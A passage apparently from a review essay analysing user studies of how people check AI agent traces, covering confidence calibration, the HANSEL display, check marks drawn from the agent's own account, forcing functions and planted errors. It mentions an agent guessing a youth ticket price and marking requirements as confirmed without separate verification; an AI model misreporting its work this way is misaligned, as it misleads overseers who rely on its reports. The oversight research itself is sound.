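confidence when wrong = 4.82

Readers of the ordinary trace were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (sensitivity 1.18), but with the overview this pattern reversed slightly (−0.28).

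This calculation uses very few trials, with only 13 wrong verdicts in one condition and 11 in the other. If we treat the verdicts as independent, a rough 95% interval for the drop in sensitivity runs from 0.1 to 2.8 points. The real uncertainty is greater because the same twelve people gave all the ratings. The data are much too limited to establish that the overview makes people more confident when they are wrong, but they suggest that confidence became a worse guide to whether a verdict was right.

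The change matters most for outputs that readers accepted, because they would act on those. With the ordinary trace, readers rated their confidence 1.41 points lower when the output they accepted was wrong than when it was right. A team could have asked a second person to check every output accepted with low confidence, and would probably have caught some of the missed errors. With the overview, the gap disappeared (4.71 for right outputs, 4.82 for wrong ones), so the same policy would have worked little better than checking outputs at random.

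Grouping the ratings by whether the output was right, instead of by the reader's verdict, shows that the whole rise in confidence came from wrong outputs. Average confidence in wrong outputs rose from about 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.5 with the overview, while for right outputs it barely changed, from 4.75 to 4.71. With the ordinary trace, readers seem to have felt uneasy about wrong answers even when they couldn't find the error, and the overview removed much of that unease.

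This grouping also explains most of the apparent fall from 5.05 to 4.71. The 5.05 excludes the two people who rejected right outputs with the ordinary trace. They must have rated their confidence at 1 and 2, because no other whole numbers fit the published average and spread. Nobody rejected a right output with the overview, so the 4.71 includes any similarly low ratings.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the rise in confidence on missed errors. Its interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers calculated three such intervals, one for each kind of verdict. If the overview had no effect on any of them, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the rise could also reflect a difference in who missed errors in each condition. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the effect strong and recommend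 studying it with a more nuanced measure of confidence.

One option would be to ask readers for the percentage chance that their verdict is right. Researchers could then use a standard penalty, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

penalty = (stated chance − outcome)²

A reader who is right 70% of the time but always reports 90% confidence has an average penalty of 0.25, the same as someone who always reports 50%. Reporting 70% would lower it to 0.21. Reporting higher confidence on right verdicts and lower confidence on wrong ones would lower it further, so the penalty depends on both calibration and sensitivity.

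### HANSEL's larger rise

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, average confidence was 1.23 points higher with HANSEL (6.05) than with the chat interface (4.82), with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.7 points (p < 0.001). HANSEL almost certainly made these participants more confident.

Better answers can explain only part of the rise in confidence. The share of correct answers rose by seven percentage points, which would have raised average confidence by only 0.43 points even if everyone had rated right answers 7 and wrong ones 1. People must also have felt surer about answers that were no more likely to be right. Some may have had good reason to, because a person who has seen the price on the page knows more than one who has only read about it. The five-minute limit may also have contributed, since people who ran out of time with the chat interface had good reason to feel unsure.

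Zhang and colleagues do not separate the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers, so their result doesn't show whether confidence became more or less useful as a guide to correctness. With HANSEL, 46 of 56 answers were correct and the average rating was 6.05. That average could come from ratings of about 6.9 for right answers and 2.1 for wrong ones, in which case confidence distinguished them very well, or from an average of 6.05 for both, in which case it didn't distinguish them at all. The researchers could settle this with the ratings they already have.

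They note that accuracy did not fall and that higher confidence may be desirable, but they also warn of over-trust. Some participants used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

Participants also rated HANSEL much higher than the chat interface for helping them identify potential problems in the agent's response (4.00 versus 2.57 out of 5). Yet with HANSEL they corrected only two more of the 28 wrong answers. Much of the improvement they felt may have been relief at spending less effort.

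### What could make readers surer

The linked overview added marks, highlights, links and two lists to the trace all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them raised confidence. Participants' comments and other experiments offer some clues.

The best-documented possibility is that people checked whatever was easiest to check. Besides the nine who checked things like the arithmetic, four checked that the screenshots matched the text. A guessed youth price would pass both of these generic checks. The researchers observed this behaviour, but it is conjecture that successful checks gave people false confidence. They also don't report how often people made these checks with each display. If the checks were equally common with both, they cannot explain the difference between the displays.

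Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks, because a column of them is very visible and some may be wrong. They did not test a version without the marks. The idea is plausible, because all the marks came from the agent's own account and readers may have counted them as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five green marks appear in 90% of runs with a right answer and 60% of runs with a wrong one. A reader who started at 50% should move to 60%:

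0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

A reader who treated each mark as independent evidence of this strength would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and reach a probability of 88%. However, one participant distrusted the marks because they were so absolute, and said of the system, "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

Seeing evidence or an explanation may also be reassuring in itself. One participant accepted results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all "make sense to me". In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information and were told that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Length made almost no difference, so shortening an explanation may not make it less persuasive. But this experiment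 measured agreement, and people can agree with an answer without feeling sure of it.

Material that is easier to read may make people feel they have understood it. In a test of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns a model's reasoning into interactive diagrams, one participant said the organised display "made me more confident in my answers". Some others felt more doubt after seeing hesitation and rechecking in the model's reasoning. Confidence ratings did not rise, with a median of 5 for the raw text and 4 and 5 for the two diagrams. Each display received only 18 judgments on easy questions, and accuracy was around 90% with all three displays. The evidence that easier reading raises confidence therefore comes only from participants' comments.

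Wording can reduce scrutiny without changing how much people say they trust the AI. Park and colleagues varied the tone of an AI's reasoning, using words such as "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. Compared with neutral wording, the confident tone cut the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39%. For example, someone who would have reported 60% of errors would report about 48%. Trust ratings did not change. Some of the drop may have been fewer false alarms, because the analysis included reasoning without errors. Still, the result suggests that asking people whether they trust a display might not reveal that they are paying less attention.

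Choosing to rely on help may also matter. In one study, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy among people who had requested AI advice. In a second study, exposure to advice did not weaken the link. If the same holds for traces, an overview would distort confidence more among readers who rely on it than among those who check for themselves. Neither the linked-overview study nor the HANSEL study measured this, although participants in both could rely on the overview or do their own checks.

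### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can continue. It might ask for their own judgement before showing the AI's, or make them answer a question about the output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach on single AI recommendations. People overrelied on the AI less than they did with ordinary explanations, but they often found the most effective versions frustrating. The apartment-price experiments also support this approach, since seeing the model's workings did no harm when participants had first written down their own estimates.

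A trace is harder to judge in advance than a single recommendation. A reader who hasn't looked up the aquarium's prices has no estimate to commit to, and looking them up means doing the agent's job. It may be more practical to have readers commit, before they see the marks, to what would count as good evidence, such as a youth price on the official site.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people each review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

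People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed statistically significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The main result, that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, therefore doesn't establish that asking it is better than asking nothing.

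A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate verdict (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). People also appeared more accurate on the tasks with errors, although the raw results show the opposite. Both contradictions would disappear if the statistical model had predicted incorrect verdicts instead of correct ones, and the assumptions group would then have clearly outperformed the control group. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention this possibility, so the result needs clarification before anyone builds on it.

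Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but using both did not significantly reduce overreliance. As with HANSEL, participants' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to their performance.

For the aquarium task, a good forcing question might be "Where did the youth price come from?", with "the ticket page" and "an estimate" as possible answers. This would direct the reader to the error, but a system would have to flag the price as doubtful before it could generate the question. A question about the arithmetic would only give the reader another easy check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest forcing functions as future work, but neither study tested them on agent traces.

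### Showing what nobody has verified

Readers might be less confident in a wrong answer if the display marked the claims that lack support. Zhang and colleagues propose flagging uncertain steps and types of claim that are often wrong. The linked overview already had a yellow question mark for requirements the agent could not confirm, but readers' confidence in the errors they missed still rose. The study can't show whether the question marks helped, because nobody saw the overview without them. Some of the errors may have been in requirements marked green, where a question mark was most needed.

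A stricter version would give a requirement a green mark only if a separate check found the evidence on the page, not if the agent merely reported finding it. A program could easily confirm that a price appears on the page, but not that the agent chose the right kind of ticket, so many requirements would stay unmarked. Readers might learn to ignore missing marks if most unmarked items turned out to be fine.

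Displays can also show that evidence is missing, as HANSEL does with an empty screen when the agent relied on no page. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how readers respond to the empty screen. A partial gap is harder to see. If an answer depends on four prices and HANSEL shows pages for all but the youth ticket, the screen still looks full. To reveal the gap, the display would need a row for each price, with "no page found" next to the youth ticket.

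Chu and colleagues' experiment with marked contradictions in documents is still the best evidence for this kind of remedy. But readers who find more errors may not feel any less sure when they miss one.

### Planting known errors

A company could also insert a few outputs it knows are wrong and tell readers afterwards which ones they missed. Unlike a warning that agents make mistakes, this would show people how well they check. The 36 programmers did better after similar feedback, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

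Scoring one person reliably would take many planted errors. Someone who finds 5 out of 10 has a detection rate of 50%, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 76%. With 20 out of 40, the interval is still 35% to 65%. A company could compare two displays much sooner by pooling results from many readers. If it also collected confidence ratings, it could see whether people were surer about the errors they found than about the ones they missed.

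The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. A wrong sum would mostly reward people for checking arithmetic, while a guessed price would reward them for checking the source. Too many planted errors would make the agent seem less reliable than it is and could lead people to reject good work. The company would also have to remove each error before anyone acted on it, which is easy with a report about ticket prices but much harder with an agent that has already placed an order.
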